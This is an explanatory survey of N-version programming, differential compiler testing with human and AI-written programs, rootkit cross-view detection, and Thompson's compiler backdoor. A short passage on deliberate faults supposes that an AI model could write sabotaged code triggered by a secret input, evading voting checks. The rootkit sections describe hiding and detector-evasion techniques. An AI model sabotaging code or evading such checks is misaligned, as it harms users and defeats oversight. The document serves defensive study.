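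Critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight-control program. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But counting identical faults is a poor way to measure joint failures, as the cosine example shows, and the UCLA team had not tested for independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. When a NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 programs developed by a method much like UCLA's, it too rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

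Joseph also questioned what should count as a failure, since the voter finds no majority, and so passes on no wrong answer, when two of three versions are wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has still failed if it produces no answer when it should. A new vote on each of the 241 values separately gave the same results as before, so the distinction made little difference in this experiment.

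The critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop reports that in a 1993 flight-control experiment with stricter procedures, no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. Mistakes shared by several teams became rarer but still occurred. Extra testing may not remove the rest, because testers often overlook the same cases as programmers.

### Whether voting pays without independence

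Knight and Leveson found that calculations assuming versions fail independently overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless. In their data, a majority vote of three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 in 100,000 for a single version. Bishop reports smaller gains in two other experiments. A vote of three failed about 4 times less often than a single version in NASA's experiment and about 13 times less often in the 1993 flight-control experiment.

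In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), Hatton argued from such evidence that several separately developed versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than the best single version the industry can produce. He thought they were worth their cost in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini agreed that the known experiments show an advantage "on average".

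The main counterargument, which the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) attributes to the computer scientist Lui Sha, is that with a fixed budget and deadline, it is almost always better to spend everything on one reliable version than to divide it among three. Showing that three versions beat one of the same quality does not refute this argument, because Sha's single version would have three times the resources of each of the three. Very few of the early experiments compared voting with spending the same money on better testing.

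Bishop's arithmetic shows why quality and voting work best together. Let p be the probability that a version has no faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty versions share the same one. A vote of three then hides the fault if at least two versions are clean, which has probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If p is 0.9, this comes to 0.972, so the risk falls from 10% to 2.8%. The vote is no better than a single version if p is 0.5, and worse if p is lower.

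### The same task with coding agents

AI has made extra versions cheap, which weakens Sha's objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct a program with little human help. They combined five agent tools with 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, 12 were never delivered in the required form, 5 crashed and 4 gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 on a million random inputs.

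| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but voting helped them less. It reduced the students' failures about seventeenfold and the agents' only threefold. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures misleadingly favors the agents, at 3.7 compared with 10 for the students, because one very bad agent program failed 10,469 times and accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance.

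Nearly all of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with three acute angles, but the circumcircle can be much larger for a flat one. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two contains all three, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would therefore report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

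The published totals fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from several agents and all three programming languages. A vote of three programs fails on those inputs whenever at least two of them belong to the group. A randomly chosen program has a 38% chance of being in the group, and a random set of three has a 31% chance of including at least two from it, so voting gave little protection against the shared mistake. Most of the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 came from outvoting the single very bad program.

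Ron and colleagues are more positive. They stress that 68% of the possible three-program votes never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and they call the method "a useful engineering strategy". However, none of the 11 admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool ever failed. Anyone who had chosen Codex would not have needed to vote, but finding this out required a reference program.

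The specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, and two reasonable methods gave different answers after rounding. Some programs written with Google's Gemini counted as failures for this reason, so not every difference from the reference was a clear error.

### Larger studies of AI-written programs

Results from a single geometry task might not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, 72% did.

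On average, a single program had an 88% chance of passing every test for its problem, and a vote among five programs had a 91% chance. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of that amount. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model helped most. But the best pair of models reached 97%, while the stronger model in that pair reached 98% alone.

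Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. These programs evaluated layouts using overall measures, such as grid size, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs can therefore fail in different patterns even when their authors share the same misunderstanding of the problem.

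Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one may improve reliability more than pairing two AI-written programs. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) formed pairs from programs by 14 models and thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools were common. A pair failed only if both programs were wrong. In one problem, programs had to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. For programs that fail once in 100,000 inputs, a pair would be 100,000 times more reliable than a single program if failures were independent. The measured improvement was 212 times for two human programs, 119 times for two AI programs, and 407 times for a mixed pair.

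On a second, simpler problem, some pairs of a human program and a model's program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. People and models found different inputs hard. On three-quarters of the test inputs, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs by commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. However, these programs are very small. One pairing also showed a 2.9-million-fold improvement, which Almeida and colleagues call deceptive because almost all of it came from the human program.

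All three 2026 studies found that AI-written programs tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that adding a second or third version still helps on average. The studies differ on how much changing the programming language helps. Almeida and colleagues found large gains, Nogueira and colleagues found small ones, and in the launch-interceptor experiment the circumcircle mistake appeared in all three languages. Changing the language probably helps prevent mistakes caused by the language itself, but it does not correct a misunderstanding of geometry.

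Newer models now outperform most of those in these studies and presumably make fewer errors. It is harder to predict whether their remaining errors will overlap less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but that programs written by the same strong model still shared failures with each other.

### Rare failures and deliberate ones

An experiment can only measure joint failures that are common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two failing together once in 100,000 hours. In a year of testing, engineers would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would calculate that three versions voting together fail about 3 times in 100 million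 hours, a rate over 300 times too low. Aircraft makers need evidence of rates near one failure in a billion hours, and testing for that would take longer than a century. So although experiments can disprove independence for moderately reliable programs, they cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones.

Deliberate faults are even harder to measure this way. None of the students was trying to sabotage the system, and none of the researchers instructed an AI model to do so, so the results show only how often honest mistakes coincide. A saboteur could write code that misbehaves only on a secret input that a random test has a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting. A million random tests would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault.

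Running separately written versions side by side would still offer some protection, because a single sabotaged version would disagree with the others when it received the secret input. This protection fails if the saboteur can alter two of the three versions. It may also fail if the same AI model wrote them all, because a hidden tendency in that model could affect every version.

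## Bug-finding campaigns: running the same program through several compilers

The students and coding agents in these experiments wrote their programs specifically for the experiments. C compilers already exist in dozens of separately developed versions that should all follow the same published standard, so a tester can compare them without having new ones written. The testers described below had no reference program. They were looking for bugs and found hundreds, and they also gathered some evidence that separately written programs can fail almost independently.

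### Why a compiler's silent errors are hard to see

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions in three stages. The front end checks the source code and turns it into an internal form. The middle end rewrites that form to make the program faster, for example by removing calculations whose results are never used. The back end produces instructions for a particular processor. These stages must not change the program's results.

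Programmers notice when a compiler crashes, but they may not notice a miscompilation, in which the compiler finishes without warning and produces a program that does something different from what its source code says. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04. The compiler turned a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returns true.

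A programmer who rereads the source code of such a program will find nothing wrong with it. The computer scientist John Regehr writes in *Is That a Compiler Bug?* that compiler bugs are far rarer than other causes of trouble, so programmers have good reason to suspect their own code first. Miscompilations can therefore survive for a long time. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) traced one in GCC to code from 2006 or earlier.

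### Differential testing step by step

McKeeman, who tested C compilers at the computer company Digital, coined the term "differential testing" for comparing several programs' outputs on the same input.

The tester first needs a large supply of test programs. Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them before most of its code has run. McKeeman's generator instead gave each grammar rule of C a probability and applied rules at random until it had a complete program. It worked at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to programs that compile, run and resemble real code. Even the lower levels exposed bugs. For example, one compiler could not read a number that began with too many zeros.

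The tester then compiles each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, which control how much the middle end rewrites. The tester runs the compiled versions and compares their outputs. In later work, the test program usually ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables, so the comparator only has to check whether two numbers match. An error in almost any variable changes the checksum, and two unrelated errors will seldom change it to the same value.

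A 500-line program that gives two different answers is of little use to someone fixing the compiler, so McKeeman's system shrank such programs automatically. It had 23 ways of simplifying a program, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. After each change it reran the test and kept the change only if the failure remained. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, but it typically reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines.

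Finally, a person decides which compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one to suspect, and the tester can check the shortened program against the C standard. Most of the bugs McKeeman found were in the comparison compilers rather than in Digital's own.

The method uses a lot of computer time to save human effort, but it still creates work for developers. McKeeman reports that developers often dismissed the random programs as code nobody would write. A random tester also keeps finding the same bug until someone fixes it.

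### Test programs with only one legal meaning

A difference between two compilers is a discrepancy only if the standard allows just one answer. This C function breaks that condition:

```c
int bigger(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
```

Suppose x is 2,147,483,647, the largest number that an int can hold on most machines. One compiler produces code that does the addition. The result wraps round to a large negative number, so the function returns 0 (false). Another compiler's middle end applies the rule that a number plus one is always greater than the number, and replaces the whole calculation with 1 (true). Both compilers are correct, because the standard sets no requirements for a program that overflows in this way, which programmers call undefined behaviour.

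Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and another 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose, for example, the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A random program that contains any of these can produce a false alarm. Compilers may also legitimately differ on things like the size of an int, so testers compare only compilers that make the same choices.

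Csmith, Yang and colleagues' program generator, avoids undefined behaviour partly by analysing each piece of code as it generates it, and partly by wrapping arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow before they calculate. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, object that these checks hide patterns that a compiler would try to optimise. Their generator, YARPGen, writes programs without loops and tracks every variable's value. If an addition would overflow, YARPGen replaces it with a subtraction, so the finished program needs no checks.

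Shrinking a program can reintroduce undefined behavior. For example, if the shrinking tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program reads an unset variable. Yang and colleagues found that the automatic tools of the time did this, and had to do part of the shrinking by hand. The generator can also have bugs. Regehr writes in *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* that the team found ten or more compiler bugs for every bug in Csmith.

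### What Csmith found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. These included 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler, whose C front end is called Clang. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The five commercial compilers each did both within a few hours of testing.

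These bugs can affect ordinary software, even though the random programs that exposed them look nothing like it. GCC's developers marked 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a new release. In at least eight cases, application developers independently ran into the same miscompilation and reported it.

CompCert did best. Its developers had proved mathematically that most of it translates programs correctly, and the wrong code that Csmith exposed came from parts the proof did not cover. After the main developer extended the proof, tests with Csmith used about six years of processor time and exposed no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011.

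Yang and colleagues also looked for false agreement, but never saw a majority of compilers, or even two unrelated ones, give the same wrong answer. They contrast this with Knight and Leveson's results. Their explanation is that most of the bugs were in the middle end, which works on the compiler's internal form of the program, and that each compiler has a different internal form.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" acknowledges that its tests would have missed an error shared by every compiler. But if two compilers had shared an error and the others had been right, the tests would have shown those two giving the same wrong result. No such pair appeared, although shared errors were common among the 27 student programs. This is evidence that compilers' optimisation bugs are close to independent, but only for the part of C that Csmith used, which left out fractional numbers, text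 strings and several other features.

### Where compilers did go wrong together

In July 2011, one day after Csmith's main developer added a feature to the generator, six compilers split three against three on the result of a test program. The program checked whether −3 was at least as large as a zero stored in a one-bit field. In ordinary arithmetic, −3 is smaller, so the answer is 0. If the compiler treats both values as numbers that cannot be negative, −3 becomes a huge positive number and the answer is 1. The C standard did not make clear which rule applied.

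Regehr thought that 0 was right and asked readers to try other compilers. With most of those, the program printed 1. A reader involved in standardisation replied that the next edition of the standard would make 0 the correct result. A majority vote would therefore have chosen 1, the result that the next edition was going to rule out.

In another case, two compilers made the same error. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) describes a program that multiplied random numbers at two levels of precision and printed any pair for which the results differed. Cuoq expected a long list, but the program printed nothing, whether compiled with GCC or with Clang. Both compilers had reduced the test to a check of whether a number differed from itself. Both also appeared to use LLVM's back end, so a single bug may have caused both errors. Comparing the outputs would not have revealed the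 problem, and Cuoq noticed it only because an empty list was so implausible.

Some parts of a language are hard for every compiler to handle correctly. C programmers mark a variable as "volatile" if the compiled program must read or write memory each time the source code reads or writes the variable, for instance because the variable controls a device. Eide and Regehr tested thirteen compilers in *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* and found that all of them got this wrong in some situation. Nobody checked whether the compilers failed on the same programs.

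In a post on whether compiler flaws are independent, Regehr suggests that optimisation bugs have little to do with the text of the C standard, whereas Knight and Leveson's students worked much closer to their specification and could misread it in similar ways. The coding agents' shared mistake about circles fits this explanation. It also suggests that compilers are most likely to share errors in the obscure parts of the language, which random generators tend to avoid.

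Agreement among compilers can change what counts as correct. Regehr thought the 1999 C standard defined the remainder when the smallest possible int is divided by −1, but most compilers treated it as undefined. The next edition of the standard made it undefined.

### Testing one compiler against itself

When a language has only one good compiler, a tester can still compare a program's results with optimisation on and off. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) applies this idea to PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, which can either run operations one at a time or compile them first. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the test programs, and the researchers compared their results in the two modes.

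Comparing a compiler's results with optimisation on and off catches errors in optimisation but misses any error that both modes share. The Ubuntu version of GCC produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255 at every optimisation level, so only a different compiler could have exposed the error. Eleven of the miscompilation bugs that Csmith found in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation off.

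In metamorphic testing, the tester instead changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Adding up a column of figures from bottom to top, for example, should give the same total as adding it from top to bottom. For a compiler, the tester needs two different programs that must print the same answer.

It is hard to write two complicated programs that always behave alike, but they only need to behave alike on the inputs in the test. This is called equivalence modulo inputs. Suppose a program contains the line

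```c
if (x > 100) total = 0;
```

and the tester runs it with x equal to 5. The second half of the line never takes effect, so the tester can delete it or replace it with something else, and the output should stay the same. The compiler has no way of knowing that x will be 5. It has to translate the whole program, and it may optimise the two versions quite differently. If their outputs differ, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of them.

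New ways of producing test programs are valuable because each generator eventually stops finding bugs. Livinskii and colleagues report that Csmith had apparently reached this point with the then-current versions of GCC and LLVM when other techniques uncovered many more bugs. YARPGen then found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. A generator stops finding bugs because its programs never exercise some parts of the compiler, so a long run without discrepancies is little evidence that those parts are correct.

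Livinskii and colleagues say that independent compilers very rarely give the same wrong answer, and that a third compiler would reveal an error shared by two. This works only if the third compiler is right. YARPGen tracks every value, so it could compute the correct checksum itself, which would be a better safeguard. The team preferred to compare compilers because each step in shrinking a program would otherwise require a new expected checksum.

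### Campaigns that use language models

Language models can write more varied programs than a random generator, but many of theirs are invalid. Ni and Li quote a validity rate of 37% for C programs from Fuzz4All, an earlier tool based on a language model, compared with 99.96% for Csmith. An invalid program can still crash a compiler, but it cannot demonstrate a miscompilation because it has no correct output. Neither Fuzz4All nor WhiteFox, a similar tool, had found any miscompilations in C compilers.

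Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses a language model only to prepare pieces of code. GPT-4o-mini rewrote functions from 146 open-source projects as small self-contained pieces, at a cost of $394. The researchers ran each piece on random inputs, discarded those that misbehaved, and recorded the values of the variables in the rest. LegoFuzz then joins the pieces into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. For example, if a variable is known to equal 1 at some point, LegoFuzz can replace it with a call to a function that returns 2 and subtract 1 from the result. The individual pieces exposed no bugs, but the combined programs led to 66 reports on GCC and LLVM, 30 of which concerned miscompilations. Developers confirmed 58 as new, and the other eight duplicated bugs that someone else had reported.

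*Mut4All* (2025) uses a model to read old bug reports and write mutators, small programs that alter test programs in ways likely to trigger compiler bugs. Each mutator cost about eight cents.

| Campaign | Compilers | Bugs reported | Confirmed as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith, 2011 | Eleven C compilers | More than 325 | |
| YARPGen, 2020 | GCC, LLVM, Intel | 221 | 221 |
| LegoFuzz, 2025 | GCC, LLVM | 66 | 58 |
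| Mut4All, 2025 | Two Rust and two C++ compilers | 96 | 58 |

These figures do not give a false-alarm rate. None of LegoFuzz's reports turned out to be mistaken, but Ni and Li had examined each discrepancy by hand before reporting it. Mut4All's 38 unconfirmed reports may include duplicates and bugs that developers had not yet looked at, so 40% is only an upper limit on its share of false reports.

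Language models can also look for bugs by reading a compiler's source code, without a second view to compare against. SemiAnalysis' *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* compares this with fuzzing, which means testing with random inputs. Every bug the fuzzer found was a demonstrable miscompilation. AI agents relied on their own judgement and were sometimes wrong, and the bugs they found were less severe on average. But they found a dangerous error in how LLVM handles memory shared between tasks, which a fuzzer would probably have missed.

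*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find bugs that rarely trigger automatic alarms, and found that the simplest worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the two most successful methods was to have the model try to prove a program correct and to treat each failed proof as a possible bug.

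Fuzzing is still useful when a language model also reads the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two such tools that Google runs on the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. Over six months, the language model found 45 security flaws and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Dedicated experiments put the potential overlap at about 60%, but even then each tool would miss many flaws that the other could find.

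AI systems now write compilers as well as test them. Claude's C Compiler, written by Anthropic's model, miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) had OpenAI's Codex fix eleven bugs, after which about 200,000 tests with each generator found no more. Codex once went badly wrong because a reduced test program contained undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that attempt. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another AI-built compiler, whose output differed from Clang's on six of 100 Csmith programs until its makers' system repaired it.

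Regehr says most of the bugs in Claude's compiler are mistakes that someone would make if they had not read the C standard carefully. Such mistakes are the most likely to recur in other AI-written compilers. Comparing Claude's compiler with an established one such as GCC is therefore probably more useful than comparing it with a second compiler written by the same model.

### Why finding bugs is easier than proving reliability

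Hundreds of confirmed bugs show that discrepancies between compilers are informative, but that count does not measure how many bugs the comparisons missed. Suppose three compilers have 950 bugs that each occur in only one compiler and 50 that occur in all three. With enough tests, a campaign could find all 950, but it would miss the shared bugs because all three compilers would produce the same wrong result. The campaign would look just as successful if there were 500 shared bugs.

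To measure how often a comparison misses errors, testers need cases they already know are wrong. Regehr and Livinskii created such cases in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* to test Alive2, a comparator that tries to prove whether an optimisation has changed what a function does. They altered random functions slightly, ran both versions to confirm that the results differed, and then checked whether Alive2 detected the change. The same approach could measure how often a set of compilers misses a known error, although planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Testers would also learn little from it about a compiler that someone had deliberately subverted to misbehave only on chosen programs.

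The success of differential testing is compatible with the poor results for independence in controlled experiments. Knight and Leveson's data refuted independence, but their 27 programs never all failed on the same input, so comparing all of them would have raised an alarm whenever any of them failed.

A bug-finder also gets many chances to catch a fault. If the fault causes wrong answers on 100 test inputs, one disagreement is enough to expose it, even if the other 99 are false agreements. Fixing the fault removes those false agreements too. A voting system in service, however, has to produce the right answer every time, so each false agreement is a failure.

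## Comparing a suspect computer or compiler with a clean one

An attacker can alter a computer so that it reports false information about the files on its disk, or alter a compiler so that it turns harmless source code into a harmful program. Investigators look for this tampering by comparing the suspect machine's output with output from a source less likely to have been tampered with. But the attacker may expect this comparison and try to corrupt both sources.

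### How a rootkit hides files

A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's other programs, such as one that records keystrokes. The name combines "root", the Unix account with unrestricted powers, and "kit", a collection of tools (Flatley, 2013, *Rootkit Detection Using a Cross-View Clean Boot Method*).

Wang and colleagues, who built Strider GhostBuster at Microsoft, collected ten programs that hide files on Windows. Five were rootkits or Trojans (harmful programs that pose as harmless ones), one recorded keystrokes, and four were commercial products for hiding private folders. All ten removed entries from the folder listings that Windows returns to programs, but they used six different techniques. Some altered Windows functions inside each running program's memory. Others worked in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program.

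A scanner that searches for these alterations directly will miss any technique its makers did not anticipate, and it will raise false alarms about legitimate software that alters the same functions, for example to apply a security fix. GhostBuster instead looks for the effect of the alterations, a file that appears in one view of the disk but not in another, regardless of how the file was left out.

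### GhostBuster's two comparisons

GhostBuster can compare the ordinary file listing (the high-level scan) with the disk's own index (the low-level scan) while Windows is running. The user does not have to restart the machine, but both scans run on a computer that the attacker may control.

For a more reliable comparison, the user restarts the machine from a CD that holds a clean copy of Windows. The rootkit on the hard disk is no longer running, so it can't alter the results. GhostBuster lists the files again and compares this list with the high-level scan from before the restart.

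GhostBuster compares other records in the same way. One is the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, including which programs start automatically. Rootkits often hide their entries there to survive a restart unnoticed.

The FU rootkit made two of GhostBuster's scans falsely agree about which programs were running. Windows uses a list of running programs to answer queries about them but doesn't need the list to run them, so FU can delete a program's entry and the program keeps running. Such a record is easier to falsify than one the system needs to be accurate. GhostBuster's normal low-level scan reads the same list as its high-level scan, so both omit the program. An advanced mode exposed FU by reading a different internal record, which Windows uses for other purposes.

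Wang and colleagues tested GhostBuster on 12 hiding programs, some of which hid several kinds of things, and it detected all 12. They also measured its running time and false positives on eight machines.

| What the programs hid | Programs tested | Time for a scan from inside | False positives from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on the eighth | None |
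| Registry entries | 6 | 18 to 63 seconds | One |
| Running programs and their components | 5 | 1 to 5 seconds | None |

The slowest machine had 95 gigabytes of data on its disk, while the others had 5 to 34. Starting from the CD added one and a half to three minutes. It also produced a few false positives, because Windows and other software wrote log and temporary files between the two scans. Seven machines had two or fewer false positives. The eighth had seven, which fell to two after the researchers switched off a management service.

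The researchers avoided this problem in one test by using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. They took the high-level scan, switched the virtual machine off, and scanned its disk from the real computer. There were no false positives because both scans covered the same contents.

### Scanning 200,000 machines

Restarting every computer in a large company from a CD is impractical. *Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise* (Wang and Beck, 2005) describes a tool that needs only a few seconds but can't detect rootkits that work in the kernel. User-mode rootkits alter functions in the memory of ordinary programs but not the kernel, so the scanner gets a cleaner view by sending its requests straight to the kernel. The paper cites support statistics showing that over 90% of the rootkit cases companies reported involved user-mode rootkits.

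Wang and Beck ran the scanner on more than 200,000 desktop computers and servers. It found infections that nobody had planted for a test, which is better evidence of practical value than a laboratory trial. They give examples rather than a detection rate, which would have been hard to calculate because nobody knew how many infections the scanner missed.

They also found a way to exploit the design of Hacker Defender, a popular rootkit. A rootkit that hid files from every program would hide them from the intruder's tools too, so Hacker Defender had a list of exempt programs. These were often among the hidden programs that the scanner had just found. An investigator could copy the Windows command-prompt program, give the copy the name of an exempt program, and use it to see everything that Hacker Defender was hiding.

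### Looking into a virtual machine from outside

A CD scan can examine a machine only after it has stopped. *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based "Out-of-the-Box" Semantic View Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2007) describes VMwatcher, which examines a virtual machine while it is running. VMwatcher reads through the monitor, the software that runs the virtual machine and has access to its entire memory and disk. Programs inside the virtual machine should not be able to interfere with the monitor or detect that VMwatcher is using it.

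Memory read from outside the system is just a long string of numbers. The operating system has the information needed to distinguish numbers that describe a running program from those that are part of a photograph, but the monitor doesn't. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap.

VMwatcher supplies the missing headings from what is publicly known about the operating system. To list the programs running on a Linux machine, it works as follows:

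1. Linux places its kernel at a known position in memory, so VMwatcher can convert the kernel's internal addresses into positions in the raw data.
2. A file that comes with the kernel gives the address of the first entry in the list of running programs.
3. The Linux source code shows how each entry is laid out, including where to find the program's name, its identification number and the address of the next entry.
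4. VMwatcher follows these addresses from entry to entry until it has the whole list.

Windows does not publish all of these addresses, so VMwatcher searches memory for a pattern of bytes that marks a program's entry. This took 10 seconds for 128 megabytes of memory and 80 seconds for a gigabyte, compared with half a second or less on Linux.

Jiang and colleagues tested VMwatcher on more than ten Windows rootkits and a dozen Linux ones, and it detected all of them. On a machine infected with the FU rootkit, for example, the outside view included a file-transfer program that the Windows Task Manager did not list. In another test, they put the files of two rootkits on a virtual machine but started only one, Hacker Defender. Antivirus software running inside the machine found the inactive rootkit but missed Hacker Defender, while the same software running outside found both. Comparing the two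 scans showed which rootkit was active as well as which were present.

The method assumes that an attacker can't break out of the virtual machine and take over the monitor. Jiang and colleagues consider this reasonable because a monitor is much smaller than an operating system and has fewer places to attack. The method also assumes that the operating system still works as designed. An attacker who controls the kernel could keep a separate list of hidden programs and run them from there, and VMwatcher would miss them because it reads only the official list. Jiang and colleagues suggest checking the kernel's code for changes, which would reveal the tampering even if it didn't reveal the hidden programs.

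### Rutkowska's objections

By mid-2005 several companies had released similar detectors, and some people expected them to catch every rootkit. The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska disagreed in *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (2005). She pointed out that a "low-level" scan from inside the system is usually still a request to the operating system, and a rootkit can falsify the answer. If the detector makes its request at a lower level, the rootkit can interfere there too. She thought a detector would probably be safe if it communicated directly with the disk's controller, but it would then need its own version of much of the operating system's disk software, for every kind of hardware.

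Malware can also leave the low-level scan alone and stop hiding its files while a detector is running. Both scans then include the files, and the detector finds no difference. Running the low-level scan from a clean CD doesn't help, because the CD protects only that scan, and the malware can make the two match by revealing its files during the earlier high-level scan. Rutkowska reported that rootkits were already using this trick against two popular detectors.

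Wang and colleagues had anticipated that a rootkit might show its files to GhostBuster while hiding them from everything else, so they made a version that runs inside every program on the machine. They tried this with an antivirus scanner on a machine infected with Hacker Defender. The scanner could recognise the rootkit, but not while its files were hidden. With GhostBuster running inside the scanner, the comparison exposed the hidden files. If the rootkit had stopped hiding them from the scanner, the scanner would have recognised it.

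Rutkowska's other objection was that some malware has no files to hide. Companies seldom restart their servers, so an intruder may be content with a program that exists only in memory and disappears when the machine restarts. Comparing file lists will not reveal such a program, even if the second view is clean. Rutkowska (2006) later argued that an intruder can stay completely hidden without a rootkit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in GhostBuster, which does not detect code hidden in a graphics card's memory or code that runs inside a legitimate program, because neither appears as a separate entry in the lists it compares.

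Rutkowska, like GhostBuster's makers, thought it was a bad idea for an attacker to leave harmful files in plain view of antivirus software. She still considered the comparison worthwhile as one method among several.

### A test on 42 rootkits

Flatley's experiment shows how much these results depend on the choice of samples. Flatley put Windows and Ubuntu Linux on separate partitions of the same disk. The computer listed the Windows files from within Windows, restarted in Ubuntu, listed them again, and compared the lists. This produced no false alarms in 42 tests on a clean machine. Flatley then installed 42 rootkits one at a time, using three of them to check that the system was working.

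The method detected those three but only 13 of the other 39. Flatley discarded seven of the misses as invalid tests, for example because the rootkit needed an internet connection or a different version of Windows. That left 13 detections out of 32, or 41%.

Many of the remaining 19 rootkits probably hid nothing during the test. Most came without instructions, and Flatley thinks they were not set up properly. Flatley ran the test in a virtual machine, and some rootkits shut down when they detect one. Others never hide files at all, and rootkits that exist only in memory would have vanished when the computer restarted. The 41% therefore doesn't measure the share of hidden files that the comparison can find, and Flatley expects the method to do better in practice. GhostBuster and VMwatcher got perfect scores in tests where the researchers had chosen programs known to hide things and had got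 them working. Neither figure predicts what share of future attacks a comparison would catch, because attackers decide whether to hide files.

Flatley's comparator raised no false alarms, partly because it ignored expected differences in two folders that Windows changes whenever it shuts down. Flatley lists this as a weakness, since an attacker who knew about it could use those folders.

### Thompson's compiler

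In an October 1983 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why a user who reads the source code of every program before compiling it might still run hidden code. Cox (2023) marked the lecture's fortieth anniversary by publishing Thompson's code with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

Thompson had added two features to a C compiler. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it inserted a backdoor that also accepted a password Thompson knew. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both features into the copy. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. The source would look clean to anyone who read it, but compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another corrupted compiler.

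Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking source code "will protect you from using untrusted code". He added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and would be harder to detect at lower levels, such as the code built into a processor.

According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson later recalled that the original attack had a flaw that made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. The users noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying stopped working. Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

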